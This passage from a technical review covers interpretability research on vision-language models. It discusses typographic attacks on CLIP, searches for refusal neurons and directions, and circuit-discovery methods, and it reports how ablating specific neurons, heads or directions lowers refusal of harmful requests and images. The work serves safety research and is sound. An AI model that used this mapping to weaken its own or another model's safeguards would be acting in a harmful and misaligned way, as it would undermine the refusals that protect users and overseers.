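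To rank the heads, Hufe and colleagues placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. For each head, they took the attention that the summary token pays to the image patches and computed the fraction that falls on patches with text:

score = attention on text patches / attention on all patches

Each head's score was the sum of these fractions over the photographs. Only a few heads had unusually high scores, and in the smallest model they were all in the later layers.

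The score measures only where a head draws information from, so the next step tests what the head does. Starting with the highest-scoring head, the procedure switches off one head at a time and measures accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pictures with misleading words. If switching off a head doesn't improve accuracy on the misleading pictures, the procedure turns it back on. The search ends when accuracy on ordinary pictures has dropped by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. Switching off a head means setting its output to the summary token to zero. Its output to the image patches stays the same, which keeps the damage small.

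Hufe and colleagues ran this on five sizes of CLIP and switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads.

| CLIP model | Heads switched off | Accuracy with misleading words, before → after | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% |
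| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% |

The misleading words had lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 27 points, and switching off eight heads recovered 20 of them. Across the five models, the recovered share ranges from 60% to 73%. The rest of the attack's effect must come from something else, perhaps heads that the search rejected because they also matter for ordinary pictures.

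Smaller changes to the heads also had the expected effects. The attack gradually weakened as Hufe and colleagues shifted the attention in these heads away from the image patches, and it grew stronger as they shifted it towards the patches. The method also worked on a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, misleading words lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

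The intervention also damaged the models' ability to read, lowering their accuracy at recognising words in pictures by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the word list. Simply finding and blurring the text in a picture was a better defence on all five models. The experiment is still useful for a component map because it ties a failure to a small set of parts.

### Finding the heads without labels

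Selecting heads this way requires labelled pictures, because the search measures classification accuracy at each step. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, avoid the need for labels by examining each head's output. They train a transcoder for each attention step in the last fifth of the network, with a separate set of features for every head, and find the pictures that activate each feature most. The top pictures for a Siamese cat feature look alike, whereas those for a lettering feature may include product labels, watermarks and street signs, which have nothing in common except text. Lettering features therefore have a low average similarity between their top pictures, and a head becomes a candidate if its features score unusually low for its layer.

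A second score uses text placed at a known location and computes how much more strongly a feature would respond if the head attended more to the patches with text. This addresses a weakness in the Dyslexify ranking, because a head can attend to a patch with text but copy something else from it. The two scores largely agree in the late layers.

On average over five CLIP models, suppressing the heads chosen by picture similarity, which needs no labels, raised accuracy on one set of real objects with misleading sticky notes from 45.6% to 82.4%. Liu and colleagues got 63.7% on the same set with the heads that Dyslexify selects. On another set the two methods tied at 70.9%. Suppressing the heads chosen by similarity lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by one point, compared with 0.3 points for Dyslexify's heads. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced that loss to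 0.2 points and kept most of the protection against misleading text.

They also compared their selected heads in each model with 20 random sets of the same number of late-layer heads. Random sets changed accuracy under attack by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, but individual draws ranged from −45.6 to +16.5. The selected heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random draw in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. A researcher who used only one random draw could easily have misjudged how special the selected heads are.

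These heads detect the look of writing. Scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B (a correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H (0.79).

The result weakens considerably once the encoder is part of a VLM. Hufe and colleagues point out that LLaVA and similar models pass the image patches to the language model along with or instead of the summary token, so text in the image can reach the language model even when the summary token is clean. Liu and colleagues repeated their search on the encoders of Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, this time setting the heads' output to zero at every position. On questions about pictures with misleading words, Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL improved modestly and InternVL3.5 did not improve. Zeroing one random set of heads from the same layers worked about as well on the easy and medium questions, and the selected heads did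 better only on the hardest ones. A set of components that clearly controls a failure in the encoder alone may account for very little of it in the whole model.

### Choosing the stage to search next

A quick first check is whether the model has understood the input. If a VLM complies with an attack image, the researcher can ask it to describe the picture or read out the words in it. An audio model can be asked to repeat a spoken request. If the description is wrong, as with the cat that CLIP takes for a goose, the researcher should first search the encoder and connector in detail. If the model describes the danger correctly but still complies, the encoder has passed on what the language model needed, and the search should move to the language model. Even when an attack image's content is conveyed accurately, the image can also shift the language model's activations away from refusal.

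Switching off the heads that read text would probably stop an attack that uses written instructions inside a picture, because the model would no longer receive the instructions. That would only confirm that the attack depends on the model reading the text. It would not explain why the model refuses the same instructions when someone types them.

Swapping a whole stage is uninformative for a similar reason. In a typical VLM, everything about the picture passes through the connector. Replacing all of the connector's output with its output for a blank image therefore turns the attack run into the blank-image run, which in the invented case recovers all 48 points. To implicate the connector, the researcher has to recover a large share of those points by changing only part of its output, such as a direction or certain positions.

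In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced which image tokens affect a VLM's answers and found that the most influential ones often lie outside the object in question. Searching only the patches that show a weapon could therefore miss the tokens that matter, and averaging over all patches could dilute their signal. If a direction fitted to averaged activations has no effect at the connector, the researcher should try single token positions or groups of them before ruling that stage out, and should check that the change reaches the language model.

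When the language model shows the large effect, the size of the effect at each layer shows where to search next. Components that write the direction must come at or before the layers where removing it matters most, and components that read it must come after. For Qwen2.5-Omni, a search for these writing components would run up to about layer 17 and include the layers around layer 8, which look unimportant when tested alone.

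Research on ordinary visual tasks suggests that the search can be narrowed to a few layers and heads. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the attention heads important for naming and locating objects were in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL, and that a handful of heads accounted for nearly all of the effect. But the two tasks relied on largely different heads. A researcher studying refusal can therefore use these layers as a rough guide to where image information enters the answer, but has to find the heads and neurons for refusal separately.

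## Finding the neurons that govern refusal in vision-language models

When a stage search points to the language model, the next task is to find which of its parts matter. Li and colleagues searched for individual neurons in ten VLMs of 2 to 32 billion parameters to learn whether the neurons that make a model refuse harmful text also make it refuse harmful images. Six of the VLMs combine an existing language model with a vision encoder, and the developers released the other four as natively multimodal.

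### From a million neurons to 500 candidates

To find text neurons, Li and colleagues started with 900 harmful requests from three published benchmarks and 900 harmless instructions, a fifth of which they set aside for testing. They labelled the model's answers by searching for 17 stock refusal phrases, then had GPT-4o check the answers that contained none. They kept only the harmful requests that the model had refused and the harmless instructions that it had answered.

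This removes harmful requests that the model answered, which could obscure the signal. But the remaining groups still differ in content as well as outcome, because every refused request is harmful and every answered one is harmless. The later interventions therefore have to exclude neurons that respond only to content.

For each layer and each type of neuron, Li and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the last position of the input. They also computed how well each neuron separates the two groups, using a standard measure called Cohen's d:

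d = (mean on refused harmful requests − mean on answered harmless requests) / standard deviation

If a neuron averages 1.4 on the refused requests and 0.6 on the answered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 within each group, d is 2. The neuron's score has the size of d and the sign of the neuron's weight in the probe. A neuron becomes a candidate if its score is more than three standard deviations from its layer's average score.

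Between 1,800 and 2,300 neurons per model met this condition. This count is not evidence of safety neurons, because a relative threshold selects the most extreme neurons in any layer. In a normal distribution, about 0.27% of values lie that far out, or 2,700 in a million. Li and colleagues then tested only the 500 most extreme candidates, about a quarter of those that passed. They would not have tested a neuron that strongly affects refusal but shows a smaller difference in activation.

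### Testing each candidate

To test a neuron, Li and colleagues ran 250 harmful requests through the model with that neuron's activation replaced by its average on safe requests. They measured how much this lowered the total probability the model gave to the opening tokens of the 17 refusal phrases, and averaged the drop over the requests.

Changing almost any neuron moves this probability a little. To measure the background, they patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. If the controls lower the refusal probability by μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ, a candidate's score is

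Z = (average drop for the candidate − μ) / σ

Suppose the controls lower the probability by 0.0002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. A candidate that lowers it by 0.0022 has a Z-score of 5. Its effect is tiny but far outside the range for ordinary neurons.

At the usual 5% threshold, about 25 of 500 ordinary neurons would pass by chance. Li and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

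p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / 500

where k is its place in the list. All the candidates up to that place pass. If 76 pass, the limit for the last is 0.0076, which corresponds to a Z of about 2.4, and one should expect no more than about four of the 76 to be false. A confirmed neuron must also lower the refusal probability when patched, and the direction of the effect has to agree with the probe.

The correction depends on accurate p-values. A sample of 300 controls is too small to show directly how large an effect must be to occur in only one in 10,000 ordinary neurons, so the smallest p-values rest on the assumption that control effects follow a normal distribution. If a few ordinary neurons have very large effects, the test will confirm too many candidates.

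### Self-repair and repeated searches

A single search can miss neurons that matter because of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this in language models, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have explained the redundancy.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures how much the rest of a model compensates when an attention head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such compensation for many late-layer heads in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied a great deal between tokens, sometimes exceeding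 the head's direct contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation alone, because removing a head tends to shorten the vector in the residual stream, and the normalisation step then scales up what remains.

A search for the components behind a behaviour can miss backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early text model. The model should complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. The model's margin for the right name over the wrong one is 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant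 backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement that examines one component at a time in the intact model.

Li and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the search. After each round, they fixed all confirmed neurons at their safe averages, recorded new activations, trained new probes and patched new candidates against new controls.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Share found in round 1 |
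|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34 | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55 | 26 | 11 | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 | 10 | 13 | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 30 | 3 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 | 38% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60 | 11 | 11 | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43 | 21 | 13 | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 | 52% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 | 78% |

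The first round found between 38% and 78% of the neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL the number found per round fell quickly, but in four of the ten models the third round found at least as many neurons as the second. The totals for those models are probably too low, and a fourth round might have raised them.

Some of the neurons found later may not be backups, because confirmed neurons leave the pool and free places among the 500 for neurons that narrowly missed the cut before. Gong and colleagues separate the two cases by measuring a component's effect before and after removing the main set, then ranking components by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 76% for a similar measurement taken only after removal. The backups were specific to the three heads in the main set. When Gong and colleagues tried other sets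 of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking did no better than chance at finding the backups.

A recent challenge concerns what the backups do in the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are already active there, working against the main component. They studied four text models that judge statements true or false, in which one or two neurons account for more than half of the effect on the answer. They weakened and then reversed those neurons' signal in steps, and measured how much each of 81 downstream units contributed to the right answer. The contribution changed almost in a straight line:

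E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. A unit with an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, so it opposes the right answer, but it contributes +1 once the signal is removed. Someone looking only at the ablated model might conclude that a backup had switched on. Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights like this one.

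If refusal too has neurons that oppose it, Li and colleagues' first round would reject them, since patching such a neuron makes refusal more likely. Once the main neurons are silenced, the same neuron may support refusal and pass the test. The list of neurons would be just as useful for predicting the effects of ablations, but it would be wrong to describe the neurons found later as inactive backups. Ahmad and colleagues also note that replacing an activation with an average removes a different amount of signal on each input, which makes it harder to compare the sizes of neurons' effects. So far they have tested factual judgements in text models, not refusals.

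### What the text neurons do

The three rounds of search identified 48 to 130 text neurons per model, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of all neurons. Li and colleagues plotted the neurons' locations in five models, and most were in the gating part of the MLP in the middle layers. Larger models did not have more of these neurons. The search found 92 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 73 in the 32B version. Li and colleagues have kept the neurons' coordinates private.

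Ablating the full set lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 points on held-out requests from the original sources. On 200 requests from a benchmark not used in the search, the rate fell by 2 to 21 points. The smallest drop was in Gemma-4-31B, where the neurons mostly affected the wording of refusals on these requests. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

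The control neurons show that individual candidates are unusual, but to support a claim about the whole set, we would need to compare it with random sets of equal size. Li and colleagues report no random sets for these ablations. The stable MMLU scores make general damage an unlikely explanation, but silencing 100 arbitrary neurons in the same layers could also weaken refusal a little.

### Crossing images with requests

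To separate the influence of text from that of images, Li and colleagues built a benchmark from 472 harmful requests. Its eight image conditions are no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the words of the request shown as plain type, handwriting or a poster. They paired each condition with the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown in the image. This gives 24 combinations and about 11,300 answers per model.

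The benchmark provides real figures for the subtraction in the invented case when the harmful request is typed out. Compared with text alone, a harmful picture lowered Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate by 13.8 points and a blank image lowered it by 5.5, which leaves 8.3 points for the picture's content. An ordinary photograph didn't lower the rate at all, so with that control the picture's harmful content accounts for the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues studied hosted models and could only observe such effects from the outside, but Qwen2.5-VL's weights are open, so a researcher can look for the cause inside the model.

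The other two kinds of text show what happens when the user types nothing harmful. The table gives refusal rates for five of the ten models.

| Model | Harmless question, ordinary photo | Harmless question, harmful picture | Harmless question, harmful words in image | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful words in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.4% | 18.6% | 32.1% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
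| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.1% | 41.6% | 59.9% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.8% | 24.8% | 54.5% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.3% | 5.5% | 19.4% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.2% | 17.4% | 32.1% | 89.1% | 99.5% |

Nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time when a harmful picture accompanied a harmless question. Even this overstates the effect of harm, since ordinary photographs produced about as many refusals in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma, possibly because the question had nothing to do with the picture. In most models, harmful words in the image had a stronger effect than harmful pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the models read the words and then react as they would to typed text, and that refusal depends mainly on text. With a harmless question, however, the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B refused harmful pictures more often than harmful words.

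The conclusion needs some qualification because Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refuse as plain text, which selected for strong refusal of text. Some models also respond strongly to pictures. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma refused about 89% of harmful pictures when given the neutral request for the steps of the activity shown. A model has little reason to refuse a harmless question about something else, because the user isn't asking for help with the harm in the picture. Refusal therefore seems to depend as much on what the user wants done with the picture as on whether the harm is in text or an image.

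### The search for visual neurons

For the visual search, Li and colleagues collected 2,417 harmful pictures and as many safe ones and paired every picture with the same neutral request. Since the text never changes, any difference in whether the model refuses must come from the picture. They used the same tests as for text but also searched a fourth type of neuron, the MLP's output channels.

The search found between 0 and 9 visual neurons per model, 40 in total across the ten models. It found none in Gemma-4-31B, even though that model refused more than 90% of these harmful pictures. It also found none in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which rarely refused them.

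Li and colleagues then ablated each set and measured the change in refusal rate on the benchmark. The figures for harmful typed requests are averages over all eight image conditions.

| Model | Neurons ablated (text / visual) | Harmful typed request: text neurons | Harmful typed request: visual neurons | Neutral request, harmful picture: text neurons | Neutral request, harmful picture: visual neurons |
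|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | −72.0 | +6.4 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | −87.0 | −0.8 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | −27.0 | +0.6 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | −8.0 | −0.6 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | −43.1 | +0.6 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| Average of all models with such neurons | 88 / 5 | −43 | +1 | −20 | +5 |

Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful typed requests by about 43 points on average, with drops ranging from 8 to 87. Ablating the visual neurons changed it by about 1 point. This difference is unsurprising because the text set is much larger. The more important finding is that the same tests confirmed dozens of text neurons and almost no visual ones.

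When the only harm was in the picture, ablating the neurons found with text alone lowered refusal by 20 percentage points on average. Refusal of harmful pictures therefore depends partly on these neurons, which fits D'Incà and colleagues' finding that text refusal directions carry over to pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL, however, refusal fell only from 62% to 38%, so something other than the 105 neurons must support the remaining refusals.

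### A 40-point effect that vanished

The visual search in Qwen2.5-VL confirmed only one neuron. Ablating it cut refusal by 40 points on detection pictures that Li and colleagues had set aside for testing, but did not change refusal on the benchmark, which uses pictures from other sources. With the same neutral request and harmful pictures from the benchmark, ablation raised refusal by 6.8 points.

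The makeup of the pictures probably explains the contrast. A single dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures in the detection set, while the safe ones came from three general photograph collections. A neuron that responds to a typical feature of that dataset, such as its style or a recurring kind of scene, would separate the two groups even if it didn't respond to harm. It would do just as well on the held-out pictures, because they came from the same sources. Li and colleagues themselves attribute the visual neurons' effects to surface features of the detection set.

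Other models show the same pattern. On the set-aside detection pictures, the visual neurons lowered refusal by 2.8 to 40 points, with a median of 17. On the benchmark, the change was under 4 points in seven of the eight models with visual neurons. The text neurons' effect shrank much less. In Qwen2.5-VL, it fell from 21 points on familiar sources to 16.5 on the unfamiliar one. A company shown only the 40-point result could reasonably believe that these neurons control whether the model refuses harmful pictures. A test on pictures from a new source would have corrected that belief.

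### Neurons and heads in other searches

A different way of choosing neurons gives a less lopsided result. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ranked MLP neurons by their average activation on harmful inputs multiplied by the length of each neuron's output vector. They took the top 3% in every layer and removed those that also ranked in the top 3% on harmless inputs. Their inputs covered ten languages and fell into two groups, one with the harm mainly in the image and the other with the harm mainly in the text.

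In Qwen3-VL-8B, silencing the selected neurons raised the attack success rate from 30.7% to 51.2% where the harm was mainly in the image, and from 19.6% to 58.4% where it was mainly in the text. Silencing random neurons gave 26.1% and 20.7%, so the effect depends on which neurons are silenced. Mathematics and visual skills scores were about the same whether the selected neurons or random ones were silenced. Within one language, the neurons selected for the two kinds of harm overlapped by about 70 to 80%.

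Li and colleagues found 92 text neurons and only 3 visual ones in the same model. Both results can be right, because the methods measure different things. Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons always produces a set, however widely the behaviour is spread, and here that set could be hundreds of times larger than Li and colleagues'. Silencing many neurons at once can also reveal a joint effect that no single neuron would show. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5,000 neurons each lower the refusal probability by 0.0001 when patched. If the controls vary by 0.0004, none of these neurons would stand out, but together they could lower the probability by 0.5.

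Shi and colleagues also trained the selected neurons to make the model safer, but this is weaker evidence of where safety is located, because almost any small set of neurons can apparently learn to support refusal. Training the selected neurons reduced attack success to 6.2% for image harm and 5.5% for text harm, while training the same proportion of random neurons in the same layers reduced it to 7.7% and 7.3%.

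Li and colleagues' search could also miss important attention heads. It tests the channels of the attention output, where the contributions of all heads in a layer are already mixed, so a head that adds a little to every channel might matter even if no single channel passes the test. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a probe on each head's output. For more than half the heads, the probe separated malicious from harmless inputs with over 80% accuracy. When the probes were trained on just two examples, only a few heads still reached that accuracy. Setting 32 of these heads to zero lowered refusal of malicious image-and-text inputs by 15% with almost no loss of general ability.

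That is evidence for heads as a unit, but the comparison is weak. Zeroing 32 random heads made the model give irrelevant answers. The control therefore shows that the chosen heads matter less for general ability, but not how an equally mild intervention would affect refusal. Zheng and colleagues also counted refusals by keywords.

### Five text directions against fifty visual ones

Li and colleagues support the contrast between text and images with a second analysis that doesn't depend on single neurons. At one layer, they computed the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs and removed the top k from the residual stream, using the same kind of subtraction that Foo and Lee used for one direction. They repeated this with increasing k and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. They conclude that text safety lies in about 5 directions and visual safety in at least 50.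 The table shows changes in refusal rate for Qwen2.5-VL, the only model with a random control. The control is an average over five random draws.

| Directions removed | Text | Random, text | Images | Random, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The text effect does level off at about 5 directions, but it is very small, never exceeding the random effect by more than 5 points up to 100 directions. Removing 500 directions lowered refusal by 27 points, but by then the model could barely predict ordinary text. The 105 text neurons had a much larger effect in the same model, so the directions seem to have missed most of what drives refusal of text. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues removed directions at a single layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues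 erased theirs throughout the model. Because the directions captured so little of the behaviour, this result can't show how many directions refusal of text needs.

For images, the raw effect grows from 33 points with 5 directions removed to 53 with 50. Random directions account for 25 of those 53 points, so the difference is 28. Removing a single visual direction already exceeds the random effect by 25 points, and the difference stays between 22 and 28 across the whole range. On these figures, the first direction accounts for most of what the method can find in Qwen2.5-VL's response to images, and most of the later growth comes from removing more of the residual stream.

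Other models fit the claim better, at least before any correction. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing 50 directions instead of 5 increased the visual effect from 7 points to 42, but the text effect only from 7 to 9. Without results for random directions in that model, we can't tell how much of the 35-point increase is specific to harm. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking provides the best evidence that text safety is compact, since removing 5 directions lowered refusal of text by 48 points and removing 50 lowered it by 52. It refused images too rarely to allow a comparison. The neuron counts are therefore much better evidence for the difference between text and images than the direction counts of 5 and 50.

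### What the search left out

Li and colleagues intervened only in the language model, not in the encoder or the connector, so they cannot tell whether the spread of visual safety over many neurons is particular to safety or typical of how the model represents images. They also did not study attention patterns or how information moves between tokens. Their search uses activations at the last position of the input, so it might miss a neuron that responds to harm at an image token and passes the information on through attention.

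Li and colleagues use "diffuse" to mean that visual safety is not concentrated in a few single neurons. They do not mean that the models lack it. Something inside Gemma-4-31B must make it refuse harmful pictures, and likely candidates include large groups of neurons with small effects, attention heads and the parts of the model outside the search.

The search can miss interactions between neurons for text as well. Each round silences the neurons already confirmed but patches new candidates one at a time. If two undiscovered neurons can each support refusal when the other fails, patching either alone changes nothing, so all three rounds can miss both.

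## Connecting components into a circuit

Li and colleagues' search produced a list of neurons, such as the 105 text neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The list doesn't show which components feed into these neurons or which use their output, so it isn't enough to work out how an attack image defeats refusal. The image might suppress an attention head that normally passes evidence of harm to the neurons. Or the neurons might respond as usual while the image adds something that outweighs their effect in later layers. A fix for one of these faults might not help with the other.

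A circuit consists of components and the connections between them, which researchers call edges. Each component reads a sum from the residual stream, and an edge is the term that one earlier component contributes to that sum. An experimenter can change this term for one receiving component without changing what the earlier component contributes to the others. The route of an attack is a chain of edges whose values the attack changes, running from the image tokens to the start of the answer.

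Safety training may mostly change the connections between components. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that text models already contain readable information about harmfulness before post-training, and that post-training does not systematically make it easier to read. If so, safety training mainly changes how later components use that information, and a list of harm-sensitive components would not show the change.

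### Patching one path at a time

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the main methods. An attention head A outputs 2 on a typed request alone and 0 when an attack picture is added. A later neuron B takes A's output as input and computes max(0, 2A − 2), which is 2 without the picture and 0 with it. The refusal margin is A + B − 1, so it is 3 without the picture and −1 with it.

Restoring A's typed value in the picture run brings back all 4 points, but doesn't show whether A affects the output directly or through B. In path patching, the experimenter restores the value for one receiver only. If only B receives A's typed value, B rises to 2 and the margin rises to 1. If only the output receives it, the margin also rises to 1. Half of A's effect therefore goes through B and half goes directly to the output.

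Path patching needs a separate run for each path on every prompt, and the number of paths multiplies with every layer. It is therefore best for testing a path that the researcher already suspects. It typically errs by missing paths that nobody tested.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) applies a similar test to groups of heads in six text models. It swaps the output of heads that detect harm between paired harmful and neutral prompts, then measures how much a separate group of refusal heads contributes to the refusal direction. In five models, putting the neutral output into the harmful run closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap between the two runs, and the reverse swap closed 39.4% to 70.6%. In Llama-3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%. The harm-detection heads therefore affect the refusal heads in most of these models, but much of the refusal heads' response must come from elsewhere. In Llama-3,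 almost all of it may come from elsewhere.

### Removing edges one by one

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts with every edge included. It replaces the value on one edge with the value from a corrupted run, which uses an input that lacks whatever drives the behaviour. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge and moves to the next one.

In the example, the picture run can serve as the corrupted run. All three edges survive a threshold of 0.5 points, but none survive a threshold of 2.5. Removing the edge from A to the output reduces the effect by 2 points, and then removing the edge from A to B reduces it by another 2. Each reduction is below the 2.5 threshold, but together they eliminate the whole effect.

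Backups cause a different error. If two heads can each produce a refusal alone, removing the first has no effect, so ACDC discards it. It then keeps the second, because removing that one as well has a large effect. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two working routes, and which one depends on the order of the search.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because testing each edge requires at least one pass through the model per prompt. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) counts 260,956 candidate edges leading up to layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, a text model. Testing each one on 200 requests would take about 52 million passes.

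### Scoring all edges by gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. If e is the value that passes along an edge and M is the refusal margin, the estimated change from corrupting that edge is

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂M/∂e

where the derivative is the slope of the margin with respect to e on the clean run. As Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. For 200 requests that is 600 passes instead of 52 million.

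The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the clean and corrupted values. Neuron B breaks this assumption because its slope is 2 when A is above 1 and 0 when A is below 1. The table gives the size of each edge's effect in points of margin.

| Edge | Measured by patching | Slope from typed run | Slope from picture run | Average of five slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → output | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
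| A → B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| B → output | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Starting from the typed run, EAP doubles the importance of the edge from A to B. Starting from the picture run, where B is switched off, it misses the edge completely. (The edges into and out of B belong to one path, so their 2 points count only once towards the total of 4.)

The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, reduces this error by averaging the slope over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one:

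score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/k) Σ ∂M/∂e, with the slope taken at k points along the way

With k = 5, A takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. B's slope is 0 at two of these points and 2 at the other three. The average slope is therefore 1.2, which gives a score of 2.4. The method needs more computation as k grows, but still far less than testing each edge. The score still estimates the effect of one edge at a time, so two edges that can compensate for each other can both score close to zero.

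The error in plain EAP matters in practice. Mehrbod and colleagues scored about 1.6 million edges in Llama-2-7B to find the circuit that makes the model comply with jailbreaks. Circuits selected with EAP reproduced the behaviour poorly when they had fewer than 10% of the edges. Circuits of the same size selected with learned masks, a method that optimises the whole selection together, reproduced it well.

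### A refusal circuit in a text model

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used EAP-IG to look for the edges behind the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B. They judged a circuit C by two fractions:

F = (margin with only C clean − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

N = (clean margin − margin with C corrupted) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

F measures faithfulness, which is how much of the effect the circuit reproduces when everything else has corrupted values. N measures how much of the effect disappears when only the circuit has corrupted values. The corrupted values came from a run on the same harmful prompt with the refusal direction erased from every layer.

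For the edges that rebuild the refusal direction by layer 15, they used position along that direction instead of the margin. A connected set of 699 edges, or 0.27% of the candidates, reached an F of 98.8% and an N of 93.9% on 64 new prompts. They also tested the 3,000 highest-scoring edges on full answers. The model refused 93.8% of the prompts normally, 95.3% with only these edges clean and 20.3% with only these edges corrupted. Corrupting the 3,000 edges moved the refusal margin from 4.9 to −9.7, while corrupting three matched random sets left it above 4.5. Restoring only the position along the refusal direction at layer 15 then recovered 94% of that drop, which is strong evidence that these edges act through the direction.

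The corrupted run limits what the circuit explains, because erasing the direction is an artificial change. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu state that their edges rebuild the direction after it is erased. They do not claim to have found how the model forms it from the words of a request. An attack might alter refusal through other edges.

Their second behaviour, sycophancy, illustrates this concern. About 3,000 edges were enough to carry the effect of an artificial push along a sycophancy direction, with an F of 91.6%. But the largest connected circuit they tried for producing that direction had 14,656 edges and reached only 77.1%. Replacing the direction alone explained less than a third of the difference between sycophantic and ordinary answers. The edges that transmit an intervention can therefore be a poor guide to those that normally produce the behaviour.

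### Learned masks

A learned mask puts a switch on every part of the model and trains the switches instead of the weights. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, start from the objective

minimise KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ Σ mᵤ

The first term measures how much the masked model's next-token probabilities differ from the full model's. The second counts the units still switched on, since mᵤ is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. Each unit left on adds λ to the total. If λ is 0.002 and switching off a head raises the first term by 0.001, the total falls by 0.001, so the head is switched off.

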